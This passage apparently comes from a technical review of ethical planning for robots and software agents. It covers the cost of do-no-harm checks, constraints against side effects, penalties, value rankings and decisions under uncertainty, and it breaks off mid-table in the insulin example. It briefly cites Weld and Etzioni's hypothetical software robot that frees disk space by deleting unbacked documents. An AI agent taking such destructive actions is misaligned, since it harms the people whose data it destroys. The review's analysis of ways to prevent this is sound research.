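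The exact versions do worse because they also check unfinished plans. Even if the search went straight to the right answer, a 22-step plan would require 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2²² = 8,388,606 reruns, and a real search also explores many partial plans that don't lead to the answer.

The standard heuristic did not help much either. In puzzles 3 and 4, it led the program to more unacceptable plans than an unguided search did (5,619 candidates compared with 4,674 in puzzle 4). The heuristic is based only on distance to the goal, so it favours running over the cat as a shortcut. When the program rejects such a plan, the heuristic still favours nearly identical ones, such as waiting for a moment and then running over the cat. Benninger suggests developing a heuristic that takes harm into account.

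Much of this computation comes from the method rather than the puzzle. In puzzle 4, the crash happens at the first time step and no later action can undo it. A program that recognised this would only need to vary what the player did before the crash, which would take one or two reruns instead of four million.

Benninger proposes another way to reduce computation but did not test it. Many sets of omissions lead to the same state, so the program could merge them and continue from that state only once. He had already built a version that stored the states reached by earlier reruns, but it did no merging, so the number of stored states doubled with every action, and this version failed to finish puzzles 3 and 4.

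Merging reruns could greatly reduce the computation needed for small models. The first hospital model has 42 states, so at each step of a plan the program would have to follow at most 42 states, once with the next action and once without it. Checking a 22-step plan would take at most 42 × 2 × 22 = 1,848 simulated steps. The proof by Lindner and colleagues still applies, because some models have so many states that hardly any reruns can be merged, but this may not be true of many practical models.

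Benninger also suggests changing the principle to forbid temporary avoidable harm, so that a planner could discard a half-finished plan as soon as it causes any. This would speed up the search, but it would forbid the robot from disconnecting a call button for two minutes of cleaning. A hospital might want that rule, but it should adopt it for the patients' sake and not to save computing time.

The puzzles illustrate what the program spends its time on, and the explanation for puzzle 4 should hold for any program that tries every set of omissions. But four small puzzles from one student project can't show how ethical planning performs in general.

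### When leaving out one move disables the rest

Benninger also found that a do-no-harm check can miss an avoidable harm because of how the modeller wrote the actions. His example is a small Sokoban board. The player starts in the bottom left corner, and the goal is to get a crate into the top right corner. One crate stands just below that corner. Another stands in the centre of the board, on the track, and a train will pass at time step 3.

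The plan is to move right twice and then push up. This puts the first crate on the goal square, but the train hits the second one.

Now suppose the program leaves out the first move. The player waits, moves right once and ends up below the crate in the centre. Pushing up then moves this crate off the track, so the train doesn't crash. Leaving out one move avoids the harm, so do-no-harm should forbid the plan.

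The program did not find this because its actions were defined for particular squares. When it left out the first move, the player was still in the bottom left corner, so the second action, "move right from the bottom middle square to the bottom right square", was impossible. The program skipped that action, and then skipped the push for the same reason. The player stood still and the train crashed, so the program classed leaving out the first move as making no difference.

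Benninger fixed this by rewriting the actions as "move right" and "push up", with effects that depend on where the player is. The planner then rejected the plan and found a five-step one that moves the crate off the track and then pushes it to the goal.

However, the new description raised the time Fast Downward needed to prepare even this tiny problem from 0.07 to 32.9 seconds. For the harder puzzles, preparation would have taken several hours per run. A different planner, running without any ethical check, handled both versions in about 0.008 seconds, so the delay was a weakness of Fast Downward and could be avoided. Benninger nevertheless ran his four puzzles with the original actions, so the times in the table are for a check that could, in principle, have approved a plan with an avoidable harm.

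It is also debatable whether the rewritten model gives the better verdict. The harm would have happened even if the player had done nothing, as with the lorry that wakes the ward at dawn. Leaving out one move prevents the harm only because the remaining moves happen to result in a rescue. Two descriptions of the same board lead to opposite verdicts, so a modeller should test how the actions are described on cases with a clear right answer before relying on the check.

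### What worst-case results mean in practice

A worst-case result shows only that some inputs are very hard. *Introduction to AI Planning* warns that such results may reveal very little about the average case or the cases that are likely in a particular field. Ordinary planning is PSPACE-complete, yet planners still solve many useful tasks, so being in the same class is not a sufficient reason to give up on utilitarian checking.

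Restricting the model can also reduce the computation needed. *Planning in Polynomial Time* describes a class of planning problems that a program can always solve in time proportional to the cube of the number of variables, but the class covers far fewer problems than general planning.

A planner can stop as soon as it finds a plan, but an ethical check can stop early only if it finds a reason to forbid the plan, such as a better state or a set of omissions that avoids a harm. To permit a plan, the check has to rule out every such reason, so permissible plans can take the longest to check, as puzzle 4 shows. A program that runs out of time before finding an objection has not shown that the plan is permissible, so it should report "undecided" rather than "no harm found".

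A hospital that needs an answer within seconds could use a faster test. For a 22-step plan, a program could rerun the plan without each single action, without each pair of actions, and without any actions, which takes 22 + 231 + 1 = 254 reruns. This would detect the harm when the robot crosses the ward twice, because avoiding that harm requires leaving out two actions. It would miss a harm that can be avoided only by leaving out three or more actions but not the whole plan, so it could wrongly approve a plan but never wrongly forbid one.

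The direct-effects test that Krarup, Lindner and colleagues used in 2022 is faster still because it takes only one pass through the plan, but it misses delayed harms.

Another possibility is to keep the exact test and use better tools. Krarup and colleagues describe the Freiburg approach as reducing ethical checking to model checking, in which a program tests whether a logical formula holds in a formal model. A program could also translate a do-no-harm check into a satisfiability problem and pass it to a satisfiability solver. These solvers often handle formulas with thousands of variables, but they fail on some much smaller ones.

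Storing earlier results can save work when the same situations recur. Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, simulated an agent that made 300 decisions across ten situations, where each possible action had a value between −40 and 40. One algorithm tried every action in a situation and then compared all the results each time the situation came up again. Another also tried every action but compared the results only once, saved the best action as a rule and followed it from then on. It reached the same values with one twentieth of the computation.

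Reusing verdicts saved computation only because the situations never changed, and the simulation covered single actions, not plans. A hospital robot that makes the same delivery every night could reuse a verdict until the situation changed, for example if someone moved a patient into the corridor.

In a later, much broader paper, Stenseke considers consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. Even a machine that could look up the consequences of any plan would have too many plans to compare. With four actions, each used at most once, there are 15 combinations, or 64 if order matters. Stenseke acknowledges that these numbers are small, but they soon become unmanageable as the number of actions grows. A real machine also has to predict the consequences, and calculating probabilities in a general network of causes and effects, whether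 exactly or approximately, is at least as hard as satisfiability.

This conclusion is well supported if "perfect" means finding the best action in every possible situation. It matters less for a planner that handles one hospital's deliveries and whose plans only have to be acceptable. People cannot compare every possible plan either, so the result is no reason to prefer a person's judgement to a machine's.

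Comparisons between ethical theories also depend on how researchers define the task. In *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, Reynolds (2005) found consequentialism and deontology equally complex. According to Stenseke and Balkenius, both required exponential time in the worst case in that analysis. In their 2020 journal article, however, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel found that deontological checks take linear time, whether they judge acts or goals.

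In the Freiburg model, a deontological check is fast because the modeller has already assigned a moral value to every action. If the program had to work out whether an act breaks a promise or deceives a patient, checking the same principle could take a great deal of computation.

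## How can ethical rules steer the planner's search?

A program that checks only finished plans can waste much of its work. Benninger tried to avoid this by using a moral penalty in A* to guide the search itself. Other researchers have added ethical rules to planning as constraints, as a ranking of plans, as penalties or as an ordered list of values. Constraints are the strictest, because they rule out a plan regardless of what it would achieve. An ordered list is more flexible, because the user can decide how much the goal counts against each value.

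### Constraints that no plan may break

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how a planner could obey Asimov's first law in practice. In one of their examples, a software robot that has to get disk usage below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up.

They could have given every state of the world a value and told the planner to find the best plan, but the planner might then have had to examine every plan. They instead defined two constraints, which a plan either meets or breaks. Under dont-disturb(C), no action may make condition C false. Under restore(C), an action may make C false, but C must be true again by the end of the plan. If W₀ is the starting state, Wⱼ is the state after the jth action and Wₙ is the final state, the definitions are:

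- dont-disturb(C): if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ for every j from 1 to n.
- restore(C): if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wₙ, or the goal itself requires C to be false.

A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the goal, and the goal takes priority over a restore constraint. The planner therefore rejects a task it can't do safely, but it completes a safe task even if it has to leave a mess.

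For example, if a hospital lists "call button connected" under restore, the robot may disconnect the button for cleaning as long as it reconnects it afterwards. If the hospital lists it under dont-disturb instead, the robot may not disconnect the button at all.

Both constraints protect only what was true at the start. If a file that should be private is already readable, the robot doesn't have to hide it. A plan that does nothing therefore meets all such constraints, so they can never contradict one another.

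The planner enforces dont-disturb while it is building the plan. Each time it considers adding an action, it compares the action's effects with every constraint. If an effect would break one, the planner has four options:

1. Disavow: if the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and the planner can add it.
2. Confront: if the effect occurs only under a certain condition, the planner can add the action together with a new subgoal, which is to make that condition false first.
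3. Evade: the planner can add a subgoal that keeps the constraint true in some other way.
4. Refuse: otherwise, the planner rejects the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

Suppose the constraint forbids deleting files that are not on a backup tape, and the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex. The file exists at the start, so the planner can't disavow the effect. Deletion always removes the file, so there is no condition to confront. The planner can evade the problem by copying the file to tape first, or refuse to delete it and free up space in another way. The constraint can therefore lead the planner to a safe plan as well as rule out a harmful one.

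Each comparison is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects times the length of the constraint. Weld and Etzioni's rule needs far less computation than do-no-harm because the planner only checks whether the harm occurs and doesn't have to rerun anything. The rule relies on their assumption that the agent is the only cause of change. If a train will crash whatever the player does, as in Benninger's fourth puzzle, their definition of dont-disturb would forbid every plan, including doing nothing.

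The search can be slow even when comparisons are fast. Refusing an action leaves fewer options to explore, but the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe plan, and may never stop if none exists. More recent planners try to recognise such dead ends early. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies conditions that must be false throughout a plan. Its program learns during the search which states lead inevitably to the forbidden condition. In a large experiment, its techniques often did better than simply discarding the states where the condition was true. Unlike dont-disturb, its rule allows no plan if the condition already holds at the start.

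For restore constraints, Weld and Etzioni's planner first finds a plan that achieves the goal, then tries to add clean-up steps and abandons any it can't manage. It may therefore choose a method that leaves a permanent mess when another method would have left none. Weld and Etzioni did not find this problem in the cases they investigated, and they suggest that clean-up is often easy because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible. Other actions, such as waking a ward, are harder to undo.

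Hard constraints can also be disproportionate. A robot that must never wake a ward will leave a patient without urgent medicine if the corridor is blocked. Weld and Etzioni intended dont-disturb for conditions so hazardous that an agent should never cause them, so a hospital should apply it to few conditions, and probably not to waking patients. They left open how to handle trade-offs between lesser harms.

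### Side effects that nobody listed

A list of constraints covers only the harms that somebody thought of. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change that is not part of the goal, and its planner searches for plans that cause as few as possible.

The simplest version counts the facts that differ between the starting state and the final state, leaving out those the goal mentions. Both routes take the hospital robot to the patient's room, but the ward route also leaves the patients awake. This adds to the count, so the planner chooses the corridor. Nobody has to specify that sleep matters, but the model must include whether the patients are asleep.

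However, under this version, moving a chair is as bad as waking a ward. Klassen and colleagues therefore also measure how a plan affects what others can do next. A plan has a "goal side effect" if someone could reach a certain goal before the plan but can't afterwards.

In the main example, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck's direct route to a factory blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, and cleaning the right ones leaves only one goal blocked.

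The number of facts a plan changes is a poor measure of harm. When the planner minimised changed facts in this example, they fell from 17 to 13, but the plan still blocked all three goals. When it minimised blocked goals instead, the plan blocked only one. In another test problem, minimising changed facts reduced them from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open.

These methods took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning. For the truck, planning time rose from 0.5 to 38 seconds when the planner minimised blocked goals. Someone also has to list the goals to protect, and Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot might protect the listed goals by disrupting unlisted ones. Some harms also don't reduce what people are able to do. Woken patients can go back to sleep, so counting blocked goals might not reveal any problem with the ward route.

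The method may become more useful if planners start using models learned from data. Modellers usually write today's models by hand for a specific task and often leave out the facts needed to describe side effects. A learned model could contain many more facts, and therefore many more side effects that nobody has considered. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete goals may become an important problem for planners that use learned models.

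### Ranking finished plans

A hard constraint gives no guidance when every available plan breaks a rule. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent called Ethan, designed for such situations. Each plan is labelled with the ethical principles it would breach, and an ethical policy ranks the principles by importance. Ethan carries out the available plan with the least serious breaches. It uses this reasoning only when its ordinary plans don't work.

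Ethan grew out of work on unmanned aircraft. In an invented case, an aircraft with a failing engine has three places to land. Landing on a sports field would endanger people, landing in a pasture would endanger animals, and landing in a car park would damage property. If the policy ranks people above animals and animals above property, the aircraft chooses the car park. It chooses the pasture if it can't reach the car park, and the sports field only if it can reach neither. If only the sports field were within reach, a planner with an absolute ban on endangering people would return no plan.

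Dennis and colleagues used formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a certain property, to show that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The earlier *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar result for a prototype, which behaves unethically only when none of its other options is more ethical.

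The proof covers how the agent chooses between plans, but not whether the information it uses is correct. If the aircraft's cameras miss a family in the car park, the agent could land on them and still follow the proven rule for choosing. The proof also covers only the plans the agent has. If there is a better landing site but no plan leads there, ranking the other plans won't find it. The agent could request more plans before it decides, but an aircraft with a failing engine has little time for this.

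The proof also doesn't show that the policy is right. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher argue that collecting values from the people affected doesn't guarantee that a system is correct. They add that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution, which makes it harder to say what properties such a system should have.

### Penalties for broken rules

A soft goal is a condition that a plan can fail to meet, but with a penalty. Soft goals can influence the whole search without ruling out plans that break a rule. *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru, 2021) uses them to add ethics to ordinary planning models. The modeller writes "ethical rules", which express preferences between ethically significant features of a plan, and a program translates them into soft goals in PDDL. Jedwabny and colleagues report that such rules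 can represent several ethical theories and combine their strengths.

An invented rule for the hospital robot shows how such a translation can work. The rule is: "If the robot enters the ward while the patients are asleep, the plan has the feature 'sleep disturbed', which is as bad as 5 extra steps." In PDDL, this becomes:

```
(:action enter-ward
  :precondition (beside-ward)
  :effect (and (in-ward) (not (beside-ward))
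               (when (patients-asleep) (sleep-disturbed))
               (not (patients-asleep))
               (increase (total-cost) 1)))

(:goal (and (medicine-delivered)
            (preference quiet-night (not (sleep-disturbed)))))

(:metric minimize (+ (total-cost)
                     (* 5 (is-violated quiet-night))))
```

The line that begins with "when" records the disturbance only if the patients were asleep. The word "preference" turns the second part of the goal into a soft goal called "quiet-night". The last expression makes the planner minimise the number of steps, plus 5 if the plan breaks that soft goal.

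The ward route now totals 4 + 5 = 9 and the corridor route totals 7, so an optimal planner chooses the corridor. It chooses the ward if a detour lengthens the corridor route to 10 steps or if the corridor is blocked. In the blocked case, the patient still gets the medicine, whereas a hard constraint would have prevented the delivery. The rule has no effect at noon, when the patients are awake, and the penalty applies only once even if the robot crosses the ward twice.

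Many planners can minimise action costs but can't read preferences. A program can translate the soft goal again for these planners, using a method that Keyder and Geffner published in 2009:

1. Add an action called "end", which is possible only when the medicine has been delivered. After it, the robot can't perform any ordinary action.
2. Add an action called "confirm quiet night", which costs nothing. It is possible only after "end", and only if nobody's sleep was disturbed.
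3. Add an action called "accept disturbance", which costs 5. It is possible only after "end", and only if somebody's sleep was disturbed.
4. Make it the new goal to have performed one of these last two actions.

The lowest-cost plan for the new task then gives the best trade-off in the old one. Klassen and colleagues use the same method to minimise side effects. In their version, each unwanted change to a fact has a cost of 1 and ordinary actions have a cost of 0, so the planner would take any number of extra actions to avoid one such change.

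The main objection to penalties is that enough minor violations can outweigh a serious one. If disturbing a ward carries a penalty of 5 and exposing a patient to infection carries a penalty of 12, the planner will expose the patient rather than disturb three wards. A modeller who finds this unacceptable can raise the second penalty above the largest total that the lesser penalties could reach. In a hospital with forty wards, that means setting it above 200. This works only if the modeller knows the largest possible total and updates the penalty whenever someone adds a new rule.

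### Values that cover the whole plan

Grandi and colleagues use ranks in place of penalties and write the values in linear temporal logic, a language for describing how things change over a sequence of states. An ordinary logical formula, such as "the patients are asleep", is true or false in one state. Linear temporal logic adds operators that refer to later states:

| Formula | Meaning | Example |
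|---|---|---|
| X p | p is true in the next state | X (door closed) |
| p U q | q becomes true at some point, and p is true until then | (door locked) U (visitor identified) |
| F p | p is true now or at some later point | F (medicine delivered) |
| G p | p is true now and at every later point | G (patients asleep) |

These operators can be combined. One of the values that Grandi and colleagues give as an example is to close external doors immediately after opening them in cold weather. In symbols, this could be:

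G((cold ∧ door open) → X (door closed))

Such a value applies to the whole course of a plan, so it covers harms that end before the final state. If the robot wakes the patients and they fall asleep again, the plan still violates G(patients asleep), and the modeller doesn't need a separate fact to record the disturbance. The modeller can also excuse a harm that the robot repairs. The value G(disconnected → F connected) allows the robot to disconnect a call button as long as it reconnects the button before the plan ends.

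The modeller sorts the values into ranks. To compare two plans, a program starts with the top rank and moves down only if the plans meet exactly the same values there. At the first rank where they differ, a plan is better if it meets every value the other meets and at least one more.

If privacy and fairness share the top rank, and one plan protects only privacy while the other protects only fairness, neither plan is better. The lower ranks do not count. Grandi and colleagues also define a version that compares how many values each plan meets at each rank. Under that version, the two plans tie at one value each, and the comparison moves to the next rank.

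The user sets where the robot's goals rank among the values with a number called the morality level. Grandi and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying and, near an operating theatre, dangerous. The highest value is never to do anything dangerous, and the second is never to annoy anyone. The goals are to reach the destination and to do so without delay.

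| | Goals ranked | Away from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | below both values | asks | asks |
| Level 2 | between the two values | sounds the horn | asks |
| Level 1 | above both values | sounds the horn | sounds the horn |

Grandi and colleagues suggest level 2 for urgent deliveries, such as blood for an operation in progress. They would not allow level 1 for this robot, because it puts speed above safety. The choices at level 1 follow from their definitions.

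Unlike in ordinary planning, a plan here does not have to achieve its goals. Suppose the person will move only if the horn sounds. At level 3, standing still meets both values, while sounding the horn violates one, so the best plan is to stand still, even though the blood never arrives. A hospital using this method would need clear rules about who may change the level and when, since staff in a hurry might lower it for routine deliveries.

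In a shorter version of the paper, Grandi and colleagues note that Dennis and colleagues had discussed a similar ordering in 2016, but without temporal operators. They think the morality level may be the most significant feature of their own model.

Grandi and colleagues also studied how hard it is to recognise a "moral conflict", a situation in which no plan meets every value. This problem is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary planning. For example, if the only value is F(medicine delivered), there is a conflict exactly when the delivery is impossible. Deciding whether a plan could meet a given set of values and at least one more is also PSPACE-complete. In practice, a robot may be unable to tell whether it faces a real dilemma or has not yet found the right plan.

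Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that the method also has trouble with values that a plan can meet to different degrees. A plan breaks G(patients asleep) whether it wakes one patient or twenty. The modeller could write a separate value for each patient and use the version of the method that counts values, but this doesn't work as well for quantities such as noise or delay. Grandi and colleagues had not yet tested the model on a robot.

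### Weights or a strict order?

Penalties and ranks can lead to different choices even if everyone agrees on the facts and on which value is more important. Suppose a hospital robot has two plans for delivering a patient's records. Plan A breaches the patient's privacy once and causes no delay, while Plan B avoids the breach but takes 9 minutes longer. One planner gives a privacy breach a penalty of 5 and each minute of delay a penalty of 1, so it chooses Plan A, with a total of 5 rather than 9. Another uses a lexicographic order with privacy first, so delay counts only when the plans tie on privacy, and it chooses Plan B.

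| | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy breaches | 1 | 0 | |
| Minutes of delay | 0 | 9 | |
| Weighted total | 5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 5 | 5 × 0 + 1 × 9 = 9 | A |
| Lexicographic order | (1, 0) | (0, 9) | B |

With these weights, avoiding one breach is worth 5 minutes of delay. The planner would choose plan B if the delay were 4 minutes, or if the weight on privacy were 10. The lexicographic planner would choose plan B however long the delay was.

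A modeller can make the weighted planner behave like the lexicographic one if delays have an upper limit. For example, if no plan can cause more than 60 minutes of delay, a privacy weight of 61 makes both planners choose the same way between a plan with one breach and a plan with none. No finite weight can guarantee this if delays have no limit.

One objection to the weights is that no one can say how many minutes a person's privacy is worth. The people who set them may be guessing, and a total such as 5 or 9 makes the guess look like a measurement. A defender can reply that hospitals make such trade-offs anyway when they decide how many staff to employ or how long patients should wait, and that a written number is easier to challenge than an unspoken habit.

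A lexicographic order avoids the exchange rate, but it can give absurd results when the stakes are unequal. The robot would still choose plan B if it caused a delay of 9 hours and the breach in plan A were only a surname visible on a label. The usual remedy is a threshold, so the hospital can rank "delivered within 30 minutes" above privacy. If plan B's delay is 9 minutes, both plans meet the threshold, and the robot chooses B because it better protects privacy. If the delay is 9 hours, only plan A meets the threshold, so the robot chooses A. But the modeller has to justify the 30 minutes, and the robot treats a delay of 31 minutes completely differently from one of 29.

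Weights suit harms that people already trade against one another, such as steps and minutes. A strict order suits a few serious values that rarely conflict, especially if each has a clear threshold. A planner can also combine the two, using a strict order between ranks and weights within each rank.

### Law as a limit, ethics as a preference

Some planners treat legal rules as hard constraints and ethical rules as preferences. *Multi-agent Online Planning Architecture for Real-time Compliance* (Hayashi, Mitsikas and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to a company that uses personal data to recommend jobs. Hayashi and Satoh had earlier built legal rules into the preconditions of tasks and ethical rules into the tasks' costs. The 2023 system has separate legal and ethical checkers so that specialists in each field can maintain their own rules.

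The planner has to move a user's data to a server, process it and return the result. It can choose between two datasets, two processing methods and two intermediate servers in each direction, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 plans. The legal checker removes the 8 plans that use the second dataset, because the user has not agreed to its use for recommendations. The ethical checker ranks the other 8 on six criteria: using less data, using less sensitive data, keeping data in the EU, using secure servers, avoiding busy servers and avoiding biased processing.

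Copeland's rule, a method from the theory of elections, then selects a plan. For each pair of plans, the one that does better on more criteria wins, and the overall winner is the plan with the best record against all the others. The winning plan sends the data through the server inside the EU in both directions and uses the less biased processing method.

The result depends on how the modeller divides the criteria. The server outside the EU is also the less secure one, so the EU and security criteria both count against it, and only the criterion of avoiding busy servers counts for it. If the modeller combined the first two into a single "data protection" criterion, the vote would be one to one, and four plans would tie for first place. So even when every criterion gets one vote, the modeller still sets weights by deciding how many criteria to write.

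In *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner*, Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues (2025) tested a later version on a network of seven servers. It compares plans on six criteria in strict order: technical safety, data sensitivity, bias, efficiency, regulatory protection and the amount of data used. So if two legal plans tie on the first three, a route through an idle server outside the EU beats one through a busy server inside it. They chose this order for simplicity, and a data protection officer might well object to it.

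The system also responds to changes while carrying out a plan. In one scenario, a user withdraws permission to take some data out of the EU after the system has loaded the data, and the planner switches to a different dataset. In another, a server's safety level falls from high to low, and the system sends the result by a safer route.

At first, the checkers queried the planner for every fact and rechecked the plans after every action. In the most efficient version, each checker keeps its own copy of the relevant facts. After a successful action, it rechecks the plans only if one of those facts has changed. In the simplest scenario, the number of exchanges between the modules fell from 16,916 to 25, and the computing time fell from 1.4 to 0.5 seconds. The slowest scenario, in which a user withdrew permission twice, still took about 50 seconds, down from 86.

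Treating the law as a hard constraint has the same problem as any other absolute rule: breaking a minor regulation may sometimes be the only way to save a life. Many laws contain exceptions for emergencies, and the legal checker uses the programming language Prolog, which can express them, but the modeller has to include them. The checker also checks each action separately and accepts a plan if every action is legal. It could therefore miss a breach caused by a combination of legal actions, such as two data transfers that together provide enough information to identify an anonymous patient.

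The checker never rejects a plan on ethical grounds. Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues explain that it selects the best of the plans it receives without determining whether any of them is morally right. If every legal plan is harmful, it will still choose one. A hospital could prevent this by adding a few ethical rules to the hard constraints, or by referring the decision to a person if even the best plan breaks an important value.

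The ethical checker also receives only a small selection of plans. The planner produces plans in order of increasing cost and stops after a set number, 16 in the experiments. If the most ethical legal plan is seventeenth in that order, the checker never receives it. Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues suggest selecting plans by other criteria as well as cost, or calling the checkers during the search so that their verdicts can guide it.

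## What if outcomes are uncertain or moral theories disagree?

Most of the methods described so far, including the six principles of Lindner and colleagues, assume that each action has one known result. They also tend to apply a single principle or a single ranking of values. In a real hospital, crossing a ward may or may not wake the patients, and the staff may disagree about whether lying to a patient is ever acceptable. A planner then has to weigh risks and choose a plan even when moral theories conflict.

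### Plans become policies

If an action can turn out in several ways, a fixed sequence of actions is not enough, because the best next step depends on what has happened so far. The planner instead returns a policy, which specifies an action for each state. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for that change. Many versions also have a horizon, which is the number of steps before the problem ends. The value of a policy π in state s at time t is the total reward it can expect from then on:

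V(s, t) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′, t + 1)], summed over every possible next state s′, where a is the action that π specifies for s at time t.

Suppose the hospital robot finds a locked door in the corridor on 10% of nights, and crossing the ward wakes the patients 20% of the time. It has at least three policies:

| Policy | Medicine delivered | Patients woken |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the ward | 100% | 20% |
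| Take the corridor, but cross the ward if the door is locked | 100% | 2% |
| Take the corridor, but give up if the door is locked | 90% | 0% |

A rule against waking patients no longer has an obvious meaning. If it forbids any chance of waking them, the robot must use the third policy and leave a patient without medicine one night in ten. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson considers such a reading too restrictive, since almost any action carries some risk of breaking a rule, as Kolker, Dennis and colleagues report in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023). The usual alternative is a threshold. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) treats an agent as respecting a moral constraint as long as a violation is sufficiently unlikely. A 5% limit on the chance of waking a patient would allow the second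 policy.

Someone still has to choose the limit. Kolker and colleagues warn that allowing more risk when the benefit is greater could turn the rule into an elaborate form of utilitarianism, which the rule's supporters reject.

### Judging a choice from each possible outcome

Hansson proposed a different procedure, called hypothetical retrospection. Before acting, the decision-maker imagines looking back from each major foreseeable outcome and asks whether the choice was defensible, given what anyone could have known at the time. The aim is to find an action that would be defensible whichever outcome occurs.

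Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, illustrate this with a company that can either make a beauty product, which is certain to succeed, or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. There are three outcomes to look back from:

1. The company made the beauty product. It passed up a good chance to save lives, and it knew this when it decided, so the choice is open to criticism.
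2. The company did the research and found the drug. Nobody has reason to criticise the choice.
3. The company did the research and found nothing. It now has neither a drug nor a product, but it took a reasonable risk for a much greater benefit, so the choice is still defensible.

The company should therefore do the research. Hansson argues against calling the criticism in the first case "regret", because people often regret things they could not have foreseen. Kolker and colleagues call this criticism negative retrospection, meaning that the decision itself was flawed.

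Hansson did not specify how to compare outcomes step by step, so Kolker and colleagues added a method in their 2023 paper. The program creates an argument for each possible outcome of each action, claiming that the action was acceptable. An outcome of another action defeats this argument if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Did this outcome break a moral principle that the other outcome did not?
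2. Did this action have a higher probability of breaking that principle than the other action?

A utilitarian can ask whether an action led to a worse outcome than the alternative and whether it had a lower expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The company that researched a drug and found nothing produced a worse outcome than if it had developed a beauty product, but the research had a higher expected utility, so the choice was not wrong by the second standard.

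The program adds up the probabilities of an action's defeated arguments, and the 2025 paper calls this total the action's non-acceptability. The total is 1 for the beauty product and 0 for the research, and the program chooses the action with the lowest total.

However, answering the second question requires numbers. Suppose the beauty product is worth 1 and the drug is worth 100. Research is the better choice if its chance of success is above 1%. If the drug is worth 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%. The company still has to decide how much saving lives is worth compared with selling the beauty product.

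If utilitarianism is the only theory and all values are on one scale, this version of retrospection always selects the same action as maximising expected utility. The action with the highest expected utility can't lose on the second question, so its non-acceptability is 0. Any action with a lower expected utility has at least one outcome worse than some outcome of the best action, so its non-acceptability is above 0.

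In the main test in the 2023 paper, a university's library system can recommend a useful book to a student who has an exam the next day, but it can identify the book only from other students' borrowing records. The recommendation raises the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%, but carries a 5% chance that the other students will discover how the system used their data. If a pass is worth 1 and discovery is worth −1, recommending the book has an expected utility of 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49, compared with 0.30 for making no recommendation, so the system recommends it. If discovery is worth −5, the expected utility of recommending falls to 0.29, so the system makes no recommendation.

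Kolker and colleagues criticise expected utility for assuming that a single number can measure every outcome. They instead sort values into classes, where anything in a higher class matters immeasurably more than anything in a lower one. If discovery is in the higher class, the program stays silent, because a 5% risk of discovery outweighs any improvement in the student's chances. This avoids setting an exchange rate between the two values, but it makes even tiny risks decisive, a problem absolute rules also have.

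Retrospection is more distinctive when the program applies several theories at once. In the last library test, Kolker and colleagues added a rule against misusing personal data. Recommending the book breaks this rule whatever the outcome, so its non-acceptability is 1. Staying silent is open to criticism only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7, so the program stays silent.

### Planning with several moral theories

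The 2023 program compared single actions, and people had to supply each action's possible outcomes. The 2025 paper adds a planner that works out policies and their outcomes itself. Its model, a "multi-moral Markov decision process", replaces the single reward with a set of moral theories. Each theory relies on one or more "moral considerations", which define what information matters (such as a number for utility or a yes-or-no answer for a broken duty), how to read it from a change of state, how to combine it with probabilities, and which results are better. People can rank the theories by priority, with ties allowed.

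The search builds on AO*, a relative of A* for problems where actions have several possible outcomes. It works roughly as follows:

1. Start from the initial state and consider only states that the agent could reach from it.
2. Use a heuristic to estimate the moral worth of states the search has not explored yet.
3. Work backwards from later states to earlier ones, updating the worth of each under every consideration separately.
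4. Keep every policy that no other policy beats, where beating means doing better on one consideration without doing worse on another.
5. Use hypothetical retrospection to choose among the remaining policies.

An ordinary planner can discard all but the policy with the highest value at each state. This planner has to keep several, because a policy that is worse for utility may be better for a duty. The number of outcomes also grows quickly with the number of steps. A policy with ten steps and four possible results at each step has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 histories, and each is a separate viewpoint for judging the policy in retrospect. A related model adds goals and ordinary costs, so a planner can act ethically while completing a morally neutral task such as a delivery.

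The case study is a dilemma from the philosophical literature. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have her permission to enter her house and take it. In the small version that Kolker and colleagues work through, Hal's next regular delivery is two hours away, and he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. One moral theory gives each death a utility of −10, and a second forbids stealing.

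Kolker and colleagues compare waiting with stealing at once. The middle row below is a third policy, calculated from the same numbers.

| Policy | Hal dies | Carla dies | Expected utility | Chance of theft | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
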